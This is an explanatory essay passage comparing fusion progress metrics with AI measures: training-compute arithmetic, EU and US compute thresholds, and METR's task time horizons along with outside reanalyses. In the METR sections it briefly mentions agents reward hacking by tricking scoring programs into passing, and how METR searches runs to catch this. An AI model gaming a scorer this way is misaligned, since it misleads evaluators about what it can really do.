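Judging by TFTR and NIF, a fully funded path III might well have run a decade or more late. Even so, a plant in 2010 would have come long before any now expected. The funding shortfall therefore probably explains most of the delay, but it doesn't show that the planners could have met their date.

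### ITER's slips and the companies' dates

ITER's schedule has slipped even though its partners have kept funding it since they signed their agreement in 2006. At that time they expected the first plasma in 2016. In 2016 they moved it to 2025, with deuterium-tritium experiments to follow in 2035. The schedule they announced in 2024 has research starting in 2034 and deuterium-tritium experiments in 2039. Much of the latest delay came from manufacturing defects unrelated to the physics of ignition. Sections of the steel vessel didn't match closely enough to weld together, and cooling pipes on the thermal shield had corroded and cracked.

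ITER's assembly is now going well. Workers installed the sixth of the tokamak's nine main modules almost six months ahead of the current schedule, as World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July. They installed the seventh in late November, and the last two should follow by the second quarter of 2027, according to Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026). Under the original schedule, ITER would have been running for ten years by now.

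Private companies promise much earlier dates. Commonwealth Fusion Systems said in 2021 that its SPARC tokamak would pass a Q of 1 in 2025, but in August 2026 the company was still assembling it. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), a post on the company's blog, says that SPARC will start operating "in coming months", beginning with low-power plasmas and working up. The post gives no year for a Q above 1, but it does give fairly specific reasons for confidence. SPARC's design target, a Q above 10, leaves a wide margin. Outside experts worried mainly about whether the company could make the magnets, and it has now tested thirteen of the large ones, which an engineer there describes as basically identical.

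Investors have backed Commonwealth Fusion Systems' plan to have its first power plant, ARC, in the early 2030s. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) puts the company's total funding at $4 billion, which the company says is about 30% of all investment to date in the fusion industry.

Helion's investors don't seem to mind a weakened promise. A week after Neuhauser reported that the company was hedging, its latest funding round had grown to $500 million (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*). A sceptical TechSpot article from the same month, *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026), still gave Helion's old date, saying the company planned to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028.

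Most of the companies' dates fall in the 2030s, so it is too early to say that they have failed as the government's did. SPARC will be the most informative test. If it passes a Q of 1 in 2027, its developer will be about two years late on a machine that costs far less than ITER, which would be a very good result by fusion's standards.

### Extrapolating the triple product

Suppose that in 1995 a forecaster had ignored every announced date and used only the measurements. The triple product was the obvious choice. By the usual estimate, the best tokamak value had doubled about every 1.8 years since the late 1960s, slightly faster than the number of transistors on a chip. In February 1995 TFTR set a record of 7.9 × 10²⁰ keV·s/m³. An ideal plasma needs at least 2.9 × 10²¹ to ignite, which is 3.7 times as much, or a little under two more doublings:

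1.9 doublings × 1.8 years ≈ 3.4 years

The forecaster would have predicted that a tokamak would reach ignition in mid-1998. A more careful forecaster might have doubled the requirement to allow for the cooler edges and impurities of real plasmas, which would have moved the date to 2000.

No tokamak has reached ignition. When Wurzel and Hsu updated their tables in 2025, TFTR's 1995 shot was still the tokamak record. Extrapolating a smooth trend with almost thirty years of data, a sound physical basis and a known target would have given nearly the same wrong date as the 1976 plan.

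Most of the growth came from building bigger and better tokamaks, each more expensive than the last, so the trend depended partly on governments agreeing to pay for the next machine. In the 1990s the US government cancelled the Compact Ignition Tokamak and then another planned successor to TFTR, closed TFTR itself, and left the ITER project, whose remaining partners put off construction. The trend broke because researchers had no larger machine to run and so had little chance of beating the record by much.

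The best triple product rose quickly for decades, stalled, and then rose again with a different method, laser fusion. NIF reached 1.7 × 10²² in 2017, about twenty times TFTR's record, although laser fusion also has a higher threshold. A forecaster would have had to predict the stall, its length, and which method would end it.

The triple product measurement held up much better than the dates extrapolated from it. In 1995, the best tokamak needed about a fourfold increase in its triple product, at a suitable temperature, to reach ideal ignition, and that is still true today. Dates projected from that gap would have been wrong by the end of the decade.

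Even a correct forecast of ignition would not have shown when a power plant would be ready. ERDA's planners listed 21 things that a demonstration plant would need and classed four of them as physics: how plasmas behave in larger machines, impurity control, limits on pressure, and how burning fuel behaves. The other seventeen were engineering and economics, including superconducting magnets, tritium handling, materials that survive the neutrons, maintenance, and the price of the electricity. The triple product bears on the four physics items and on almost none of the others. Rowberg expected the engineering to be about as difficult as the science.

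Fusion's announced dates slipped later even as the measurements improved. Rowberg reports that the fusion power produced in tokamaks rose by a factor of nearly a trillion in thirty years. Over roughly the same period, American officials went from promising a demonstration plant in the 1990s to promising none. The physicists had made that much progress and still had a long way to go. To predict a date, a forecaster needs to know both how much work remains and how fast people will do it. For fusion, that speed depended on budgets, manufacturing, and engineering problems that nobody had yet tried to solve.

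### When the metric feeds the hype

Good measurements helped to produce the bad date of 2000. Tokamaks improved so quickly in the 1970s that researchers became optimistic about breaking even, and Rowberg names those successes as one of the reasons Congress passed the 1980 Act. The Act says that a decade of major progress "instills confidence" that fusion power is achievable. Carter (1980), in *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 Statement on Signing H.R. 6308*, called the experimental results "highly encouraging so far". The results were encouraging, but it was a mistake to treat the rate of progress in plasma physics as the rate of progress towards a power plant.

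A precise number can also mislead people about what has been achieved, and scientific gain (Q) does this especially easily. Q leaves out the electricity that the machine draws, but in 1983 GAO explained break-even to Congress as a reaction that generates "as much power as it consumes". A member of Congress could reasonably have pictured a machine that ran itself. Dean, writing for other fusion specialists, generously described TFTR, JET and a Japanese tokamak as "approximating" scientific break-even, although TFTR had produced little more than a quarter of the energy used to heat its plasma.

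Shankland's post continues the habit by calling a Q above 1 "net fusion energy" and saying that it will clear the way for fusion to spread across the world's power grids. The phrase is defensible because the post explains what Q means. But it differs by only one word from "net energy", which most people would take to mean that the machine produces more energy than it uses.

Suppose a tokamak's heating systems turn half of their electricity into heat in the plasma. By the same arithmetic that gave a laser plant a minimum Q of 24, the machine at a Q of 1 would recover only 40% of the electricity used for heating. It would need a Q of 4 just to power its own heating, before counting the electricity used by its magnets and other systems. SPARC will not generate any electricity, whatever Q it reaches.

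This problem lies partly in the publicity rather than the metric. Anyone who knows the inputs can check a gain by redoing the calculation above, which they can't do with a promise about 2028. But few voters or investors will do the calculation, and a number with a decimal point sounds more trustworthy than a date. The simplest protection is to state the input along with every gain.

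## Training compute, the one AI measure in physical units

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Its unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A FLOP is as well defined as a joule, and no other common measure of AI has such a well-defined unit. But training compute, like the joules put into a fusion shot, measures an input, and safety planners want to know what the trained model can do.

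### Counting the operations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. The computer multiplies a number by the parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. With P for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, the total is:

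C ≈ 6 · P · D

Meta published both figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model it released in 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A small model can take more compute to train than a larger one if it trains on more text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain this calculation to companies, give the example of a 3.8-billion-parameter model that took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. Another model, with only 600 million parameters, took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP because its developer used eleven times as much text.

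Many developers no longer publish these figures. Outsiders then work from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips (N) by the length of the run in seconds (L), the chips' top speed (H) and the share of that speed they actually reach (U):

C = N · L · H · U

In one of the Commission's examples, a training run took 370,000 chip-hours on chips that can do 989 trillion operations per second. If the chips averaged half their top speed, the total was about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP. *Estimation*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts the usual range for large runs at 30–50% of top speed. When the percentage for a run is missing, Epoch estimates it from comparable models of the same period. At 30%, the total in the Commission's example would be about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. An outsider who also has to guess the number of chips and the length of the run could easily be wrong by much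 more.

Like fusion gain, the total also depends on what is counted. The Commission wants companies to count nearly all the compute that contributes to a model's abilities. If a company generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments whose results it discards, and the training of separate models that grade the main model's answers. Every operation counts equally, even though chips do less precise arithmetic faster. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in the final estimate.

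### Where the law draws its lines

Legislators use training compute to decide which AI developers have extra safety duties. Under the EU's AI Act, a model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train counts as having "high-impact capabilities" unless its developer shows otherwise. The July 2026 text of the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* keeps that figure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ FLOP. Illinois has adopted the same threshold, according to METR's 2026 comparison of the laws.

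| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Timing | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 |
| Duties above the line | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Much the same as California, but report incidents within 72 hours |
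| Extra duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | None | Publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks | As in California, with a more detailed framework |
| Largest fine | 3% of global turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is almost four times the European threshold but well under half the American one. When *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* appeared in February 2025, no known model had crossed the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

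In Europe, the developer of a model that crosses a compute threshold has to find out how dangerous the model is and deal with the risks. Crossing a threshold doesn't make a model illegal. The developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but the Commission won't exempt a model because of safeguards the developer has added. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to inspect models and restrict their sale.

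Compute suits this purpose partly because developers have to reserve chips well before a large run, so they can estimate roughly how much compute a model will take before it exists. Nobody can run a benchmark that early. The Commission expects companies to make the estimate before they start training and to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. Compute also can't saturate, because it has no maximum. The Commission nevertheless calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

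### The same ability for less compute

Researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation, such as better model designs and cleaner training data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a review revised in February 2026, compares three estimates of the pace. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) put the improvement at about threefold a year.

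These figures are close, but they don't all measure the same thing. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the saving in running models, not in training them, from the fall in prices for openly available models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models by putting them and the benchmarks on a single scale. It found faster improvement than earlier work had, but its results were broadly consistent with that work.

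A far higher estimate comes from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has used to reach each level of ability. That amount falls by a factor of 60 per year on a subjectively weighted average across levels, and by a factor of 16 at the median. The estimate measures how much less compute later developers need to catch up, and some of the reduction probably comes from copying stronger models rather than from better algorithms.

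Suppose an ability took 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2023. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, the ability would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP by the end of 2026. It would take about 2 × 10²¹ if the compute fell sixteenfold each year, and 5 × 10¹⁹ if it fell sixtyfold. The last figure is roughly a two-thousandth of what the Commission considers typical for a model with a billion parameters. That is hard to believe, so the sixtyfold rate probably can't last three years for any one level of ability. Three- or fourfold a year is a reasonable central estimate for the saving from better algorithms, and the saving when catching up to an existing ability is probably a good deal faster.

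Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon cross the European compute threshold. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. An update could serve either of two aims, but a single number can't serve both, because they would move the threshold in opposite directions. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, so the threshold should rise as the best models take more compute. But if the aim is to catch a fixed danger, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a virus, the threshold should fall by a factor of three or more every year.

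Some researchers account for better algorithms by using "effective compute", which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a new method needs a third of the compute the old one did, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method counts as 3 × 10²⁵. Effective compute is useful for forecasting, but it lacks raw compute's main advantage of being a simple count, because researchers have to measure what models can do to work out the gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also discusses whether the gain depends on the size of the run. If a method saves threefold on a small model and tenfold on a large one, no single multiplier converts training compute into effective compute.

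### What the training count leaves out

The 6 · P · D formula works well when training consists almost entirely of predicting text, but less well for reinforcement learning, the later training on problems with checkable answers. The developer may discard most of the model's attempts, so the amount of training text no longer determines the total compute. The American laws explicitly include this compute. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that SB 53 adds the compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run. However, outsiders have few ways to learn how many attempts the developer ran.

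Users can also add compute after training by letting a model reason for longer or try repeatedly. A dense model the size of Llama 3.1 405B performs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations, while a hundred attempts of 100,000 tokens each take 8 × 10¹⁸, ten thousand times as many. If the extra computation solves harder problems, the system becomes more capable with no change in its training compute. Because of this extra computation, the best benchmark results can cost thousands of dollars to produce. Gundlach and colleagues give OpenAI's breakthrough on the ARC-AGI benchmark as an example.

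The largest gap is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Suppose a company has a model of Llama's size generate a trillion tokens and then trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the text takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP and training the small model takes about 5 × 10²². The total is less than a tenth of the European threshold, although the large model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company counts the compute used to generate the text, unless the text is publicly accessible. It doesn't count the compute used to train the large model. The small model may match the large one on the capability that matters for safety, though it probably won't match it on everything.

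New York tried to close this gap. The original RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The governor negotiated an amendment and signed it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no distillation clause and counts only the original training run and the developer's later modifications to that model.

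### Scaling laws and the missing energy balance

Training compute is an input, like the heating power of a tokamak or the energy of NIF's laser. In fusion too, input alone is a poor guide to output. When NIF repeated a target design, for example, it got a much higher gain. But physicists can explain the steps between input and output, because Lawson's energy balance connects the state of the heated fuel to ignition.

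For AI, the nearest thing to such a theory is a set of scaling laws. These describe how a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, falls as developers use more compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that, over a very wide range, loss (L) follows a simple curve:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. Developers can use small training runs to predict the loss of a large one. The Commission accepts forecasts based on scaling as evidence of what a model will be able to do.

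Still, the curve is fitted to experiments, and a better training method can shift it. More importantly, it predicts only the loss. We can't infer from an 11% improvement in predicting text whether a model can break into a bank, and nobody has found a value of the loss at which models become dangerous.

Tokamak designers also use fitted scaling laws, which predict confinement time from a machine's size, magnetic field and heating power. They can put the predicted time into Lawson's formula to see how close the machine should come to ignition. AI researchers have fitted scaling laws too, but no equivalent of Lawson's formula to put the predictions into.

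### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept that compute is a rough guide. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) acknowledges Sara Hooker's criticism that compute is a questionable proxy for risk and that the thresholds may soon be obsolete. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using compute only as an "initial filter" that selects models for closer testing and some precautions. Decisions about particular dangers would then depend on the test results. The laws mostly follow this pattern. New York, for instance, uses compute and revenue to decide which developers must set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

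This is a good answer to most of the criticism. A filter can be crude if it rarely misses a dangerous model, since catching a harmless one leads only to some testing and paperwork. The filter should work as long as dangerous abilities appear first in the largest training runs. They probably will, because the companies with the most compute also tend to have the best algorithms.

The filter is much weaker against later models. If an ability first appears in a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP and the compute needed to reproduce it falls threefold each year, a developer could reproduce it with 10²⁵ FLOP in about two years, or in ten months at MIRI's median rate. After that, a model with the same dangerous ability could stay below even the European threshold. The Commission can still impose the duties on such a model by naming it individually. California has no such power, though the state's Department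 of Technology can advise the Legislature to redefine which developers the law covers, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

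## Task length as a measure of AI ability

Developers need less compute every year to reach the same ability, so a direct measure of ability has to test the finished model. METR's time horizon does this and gives the result in hours of human work. A horizon of two hours means that an AI agent has about an even chance of completing a software task that would take a skilled person two hours. The unit is familiar, but the number is a statistical estimate that people often misread.

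### How METR gets the number

METR starts with tasks mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest require only looking up a fact, while harder ones require writing a working program or training a classifier. Each comes with complete instructions and a program that scores the answer. For METR's first results, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) combined two existing sets of tasks with 66 new short ones. By early 2026 the suite had 228 tasks.

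METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals average about five years of relevant experience and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. Each task typically gets about four attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which stops one very slow person from dominating the result. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Fithian notes that METR had too few usable times for 29% of the 228 tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

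An agent then attempts each task six times. Agents sometimes trick the scoring program into giving a pass, which researchers call reward hacking. To catch this, METR searches the runs for signs of it and has several people review the suspicious ones.

METR ignores how long the agent took. It plots the agent's success rate against the human time for each task and fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% on short tasks to near zero on long ones:

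P = σ(α · (log h − log t))

Here P is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is a function that turns any number into a probability. The two adjustable numbers in the fit are α, which describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the horizon. On a task of length h, the expression in brackets is zero, so P is 50%.

Suppose an invented agent attempts ten tasks at each of five lengths, six times each. That makes 60 runs per length.

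| Human time | Successful runs out of 60 | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 48 | 4 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 40 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 hours | 30 | Even |
| 4 hours | 20 | 1 to 2 |
| 8 hours | 12 | 1 to 4 |

The agent's odds of success halve each time the tasks double in length, which corresponds to α = 1. The curve crosses 50% at two hours, so the agent's 50% horizon is two hours. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is 30 minutes for this agent.

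In real models the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is slightly wider. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and o3's horizons were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes. For someone who needs an agent to succeed four times in five, the relevant horizon is therefore about a fifth of the headline figure.

A model can improve on long tasks and get a lower 80% horizon, as METR (2026) acknowledges, because the same two numbers determine the whole curve. Suppose the invented agent improves on the eight-hour tasks, from 12 successes to 20, and performs the same as before on all the others. Refitting the curve raises the 50% horizon to 2 hours 20 minutes, but it also flattens the curve, so the 80% horizon drops from 30 minutes to about 24.

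### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an agent can work before it fails. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up, so a developer can't claim a long horizon by giving an agent many small jobs. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

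The people METR times for comparison are also new to the project, so METR suggests thinking of them as new hires or freelancers. An engineer who has worked on the same code for years might finish much faster.

Even "50%" is ambiguous. It could mean that an agent always completes the same half of all two-hour tasks and never the rest, or that it completes every two-hour task half the time. Actual results fall in between. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian, with Drew Nguyen, found the same tendency across models. Of the sets of repeated runs, 83% were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each run were an independent draw from the fitted curve.

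A time-horizon curve doesn't show why agents fail on longer tasks. An agent might make mistakes at a steady rate, so that longer work gives it more chances to go wrong, or the long tasks might contain steps it can't do at all. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), repeated runs of the same task can identify the rate at which agents fail as they work through it, but time-horizon curves can't.

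An AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do every job that people do in eight-hour days. Most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and results that no program can score. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

### From under an hour to 27 hours

GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. In March 2025, the best model METR had measured, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of just under an hour. METR's David Rein explained the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 in an interview on episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), and Cotra gave the figure for Opus 4.6. The latest results are in METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues.

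| Model | METR's result published | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Best public models | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |

METR changed its tasks twice in this period, so the rows are not strictly comparable. METR (2026) explained in its February progress report that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, which was too short for the newest models. The November report uses a new set of harder tasks that still have checkable answers.

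An increase from 50 minutes to 27 hours in 20 months is about five doublings, or one every four months. Kinniment and colleagues put the current doubling time at 3.6 months. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gave longer doubling times of about 210 days over the long run, 185 days for 2024, and 135 days for 2025 up to then. So horizons have been growing exponentially, and the growth rate seems to have increased.

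### Do the numbers survive reanalysis?

METR publishes its data, so outsiders can reanalyze it. The logistic formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian and Nguyen dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks, letting the data determine how difficulty rises with the time a task takes people. Difficulty rose fairly steadily except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

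Fithian and Nguyen's curves predicted held-out results better than the standard method did on all twelve scores they calculated. The gain came largely from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly of GPT-4's generation. The new estimates for some of these models fell outside METR's original error bars. For the strongest models the two methods nearly agree, and Fithian and Nguyen don't dispute the exponential growth. Their result is mainly a reason to distrust comparisons that start in the flat region, and a warning that there could be another flat region among tasks longer than a day.

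The human times are a bigger source of error. METR's fit treats each of them as exact, even when it comes from a few people or an expert's guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. If METR's times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. The true value of a reported 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

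An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, because the ratios between horizons stay the same. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals only about four months of progress. A forecaster can tolerate an error of that size, but it would be serious for someone who had to act when the horizon reached exactly 24 hours.

Leaving out failed human attempts also biases the result. If two of four engineers give up on a task, METR bases its figure on the two who finished, which makes the task look shorter than it would be for a typical engineer. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28–47%.

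METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the doubling time. These people would have finished faster, so the measured times for long tasks would be too short, and the horizons of recent models would be too low compared with those of older ones. Real progress would then be faster than the chart shows. Nobody outside METR has the data to test for this bias.

METR's own choices also affect the results. When it corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026, its horizon estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, and METR (2026) warned that such choices were having a growing effect as fewer tasks remained that models couldn't do. The first two versions of the task suite give similar trends, but this is only mildly reassuring because they share 155 tasks.

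Most of these checks concern the past. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found four reasonable trend models that fit METR's data equally well but give very different forecasts. Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude, a far larger error than anyone has found in the 50% horizons.

### Task horizons inside OpenAI and Google

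This reanalysis can't show whether METR's tasks resemble real work. Nathan Witkin argued in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* that they don't. METR partly agrees, saying that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work and that agents did worse on messier ones. Until recently, nobody could say how much worse agents did in ordinary use, because no company had published the figures.

OpenAI published success rates by task length in November 2026, in its second report on how its researchers use agents. For jobs that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For jobs of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The human times are estimates, because OpenAI didn't time people doing the same jobs.

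METR's formula can be used to estimate a rough horizon from these percentages. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the two bands are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. A logistic curve through the March figures crosses 50% at about 50 minutes, and one through the October figures crosses it at about 2.2 hours. By this estimate, agents at OpenAI had a 50% horizon about a twelfth as long as the best in METR's November report. Their horizon was doubling roughly every five months, somewhat slower than METR's figure of 3.6 months.

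The technology writer Ramez Naam estimates a much larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success and finds that, for matched models, the benchmark figures are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, Naam puts the benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam concludes that the famous charts are badly misleading about both what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

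Naam reconstructed the benchmark horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many other benchmarks, rather than using METR's measurements. METR's results suggest that 26.7 hours is far too high for an 80% horizon. The longest 50% horizon in the November report was 27 hours, and if the newest models have success curves like those of GPT-5 and o3, their 80% horizons should be about five or six hours. That is 25 to 30 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, which is close to the claimed 33-fold gap but far below the 133-fold one. If Naam meant the 26.7 hours as a 50% horizon, the 133-fold comparison is invalid because it mixes two success rates.

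The choice of 80% also strongly affects the result. The curves through OpenAI's two bands give an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. That is close to Naam's 12 minutes and shows little growth, although agents had doubled their success rate in one band and nearly tripled it in the other. They improved most on the longer jobs, so the curve flattened, as it did for the invented agent. The success rate in both bands is also far below 80%, so calculating the 80% horizon means extending the curve well below two hours. The 50% horizon, which is much closer to the data, more than doubled.

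### Is it a fair comparison?

OpenAI's researchers know their own code. If they estimate how long a job would take someone like themselves, a job they put at three hours might take one of METR's newcomers a whole day. METR says its human times probably overestimate how long an expert would need, because its newcomers lack that familiarity. This could explain much of the gap without any difference in what the agents can do.

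The standard of success also differs, since METR mostly counts a task as done when a program accepts the answer, whereas a researcher at OpenAI presumably needs a usable result. METR found in a follow-up study that agents' performance "drops substantially" when people judge the work as a whole. This supports Naam's view, because usability matters more outside a benchmark than passing an automated check.

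Naam also lists three objections from critics. One is that the Epoch index may be a poor basis for reconstructing horizons, and the 26.7-hour figure supports this. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies that published data. That could explain some of the difference between the 133-fold gap and the 33-fold gap, but not the 33-fold gap itself, because Naam matched the models in that comparison.

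The last objection is that some of the jobs people give to agents are impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist or make an unworkable idea work. If one job in five is impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds only 80% of the time on jobs of any length, and an ordinary agent has no 80% horizon. Impossible jobs affect a 50% horizon much less. Without knowing how many of the jobs a good engineer would have completed, nobody can tell how much of the 12-minute figure is due to the agents and how much to the jobs.

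Human help is a smaller complication. OpenAI's October figures exclude jobs that agents finished only because a person stepped in. This is the right choice for a comparison with METR's results, because METR's agents get no help either. But the figures therefore understate how much a researcher can get done with an agent.

Google's published conclusions are at least consistent with Naam's picture. Its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and says that people remain involved even in the parts Google has begun to automate.

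Naam is right that a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do more than three days of an employee's ordinary work. METR had already said so, and the 50% figures from OpenAI suggest an afternoon's work at most. There is much weaker support for the claim that progress inside the companies is far slower than the chart shows. That claim depends on the 80% horizon, which is less reliable than the 50% horizon, and seven months of data from one company can't settle it.

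### The five requirements

The time horizon's main strength is that it makes different systems comparable. METR can give the same tasks to people and to any model, regardless of who built it or how it works, without the conversions that Wurzel and Hsu had to make for fusion machines. However, the comparison holds only within one kind of work, and METR has to choose suitable software for each agent, which could favour some models over others.

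In fusion, fuel with the right temperature and n·τ ignites in any laboratory, but how well an AI's time horizon predicts its success depends on the type of work. On METR's own software tasks, human time predicts success well, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where the relationship is flat. Fithian and Nguyen cite METR's finding that human time had little to do with success at understanding videos, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of office work. The type of job also matters a great deal at OpenAI. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents there succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those writing the code that runs finished models.

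A scale in hours has no upper limit, but the supply of long tasks to test models on is limited. Before the November update, METR marked every time horizon above 16 hours as unreliable.

The time horizon can also rise without equal progress in real work. One crude cause is reward hacking, which METR checks for. The effect of training is harder to correct for. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and METR's suite consists mostly of such tasks. A developer who trains heavily on them will raise the horizon, but nobody knows how much of the gain carries over to other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) treats this as the main open question about the chart, and METR has begun to add tasks that call for judgement.

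The most serious failure is that no theory gives a dangerous horizon, whereas Lawson's calculation gave fusion a target. People who need a target have to choose one. OpenAI, for example, defines its research intern partly by tasks that would take a skilled researcher "a few days". If that means three eight-hour days, the threshold is 24 hours, which the best public models have passed on METR's tasks. Yet OpenAI's agents were failing most jobs of four to eight hours unless someone helped. Whether AI has passed the threshold depends on whose tasks count and how often the agent has to succeed.

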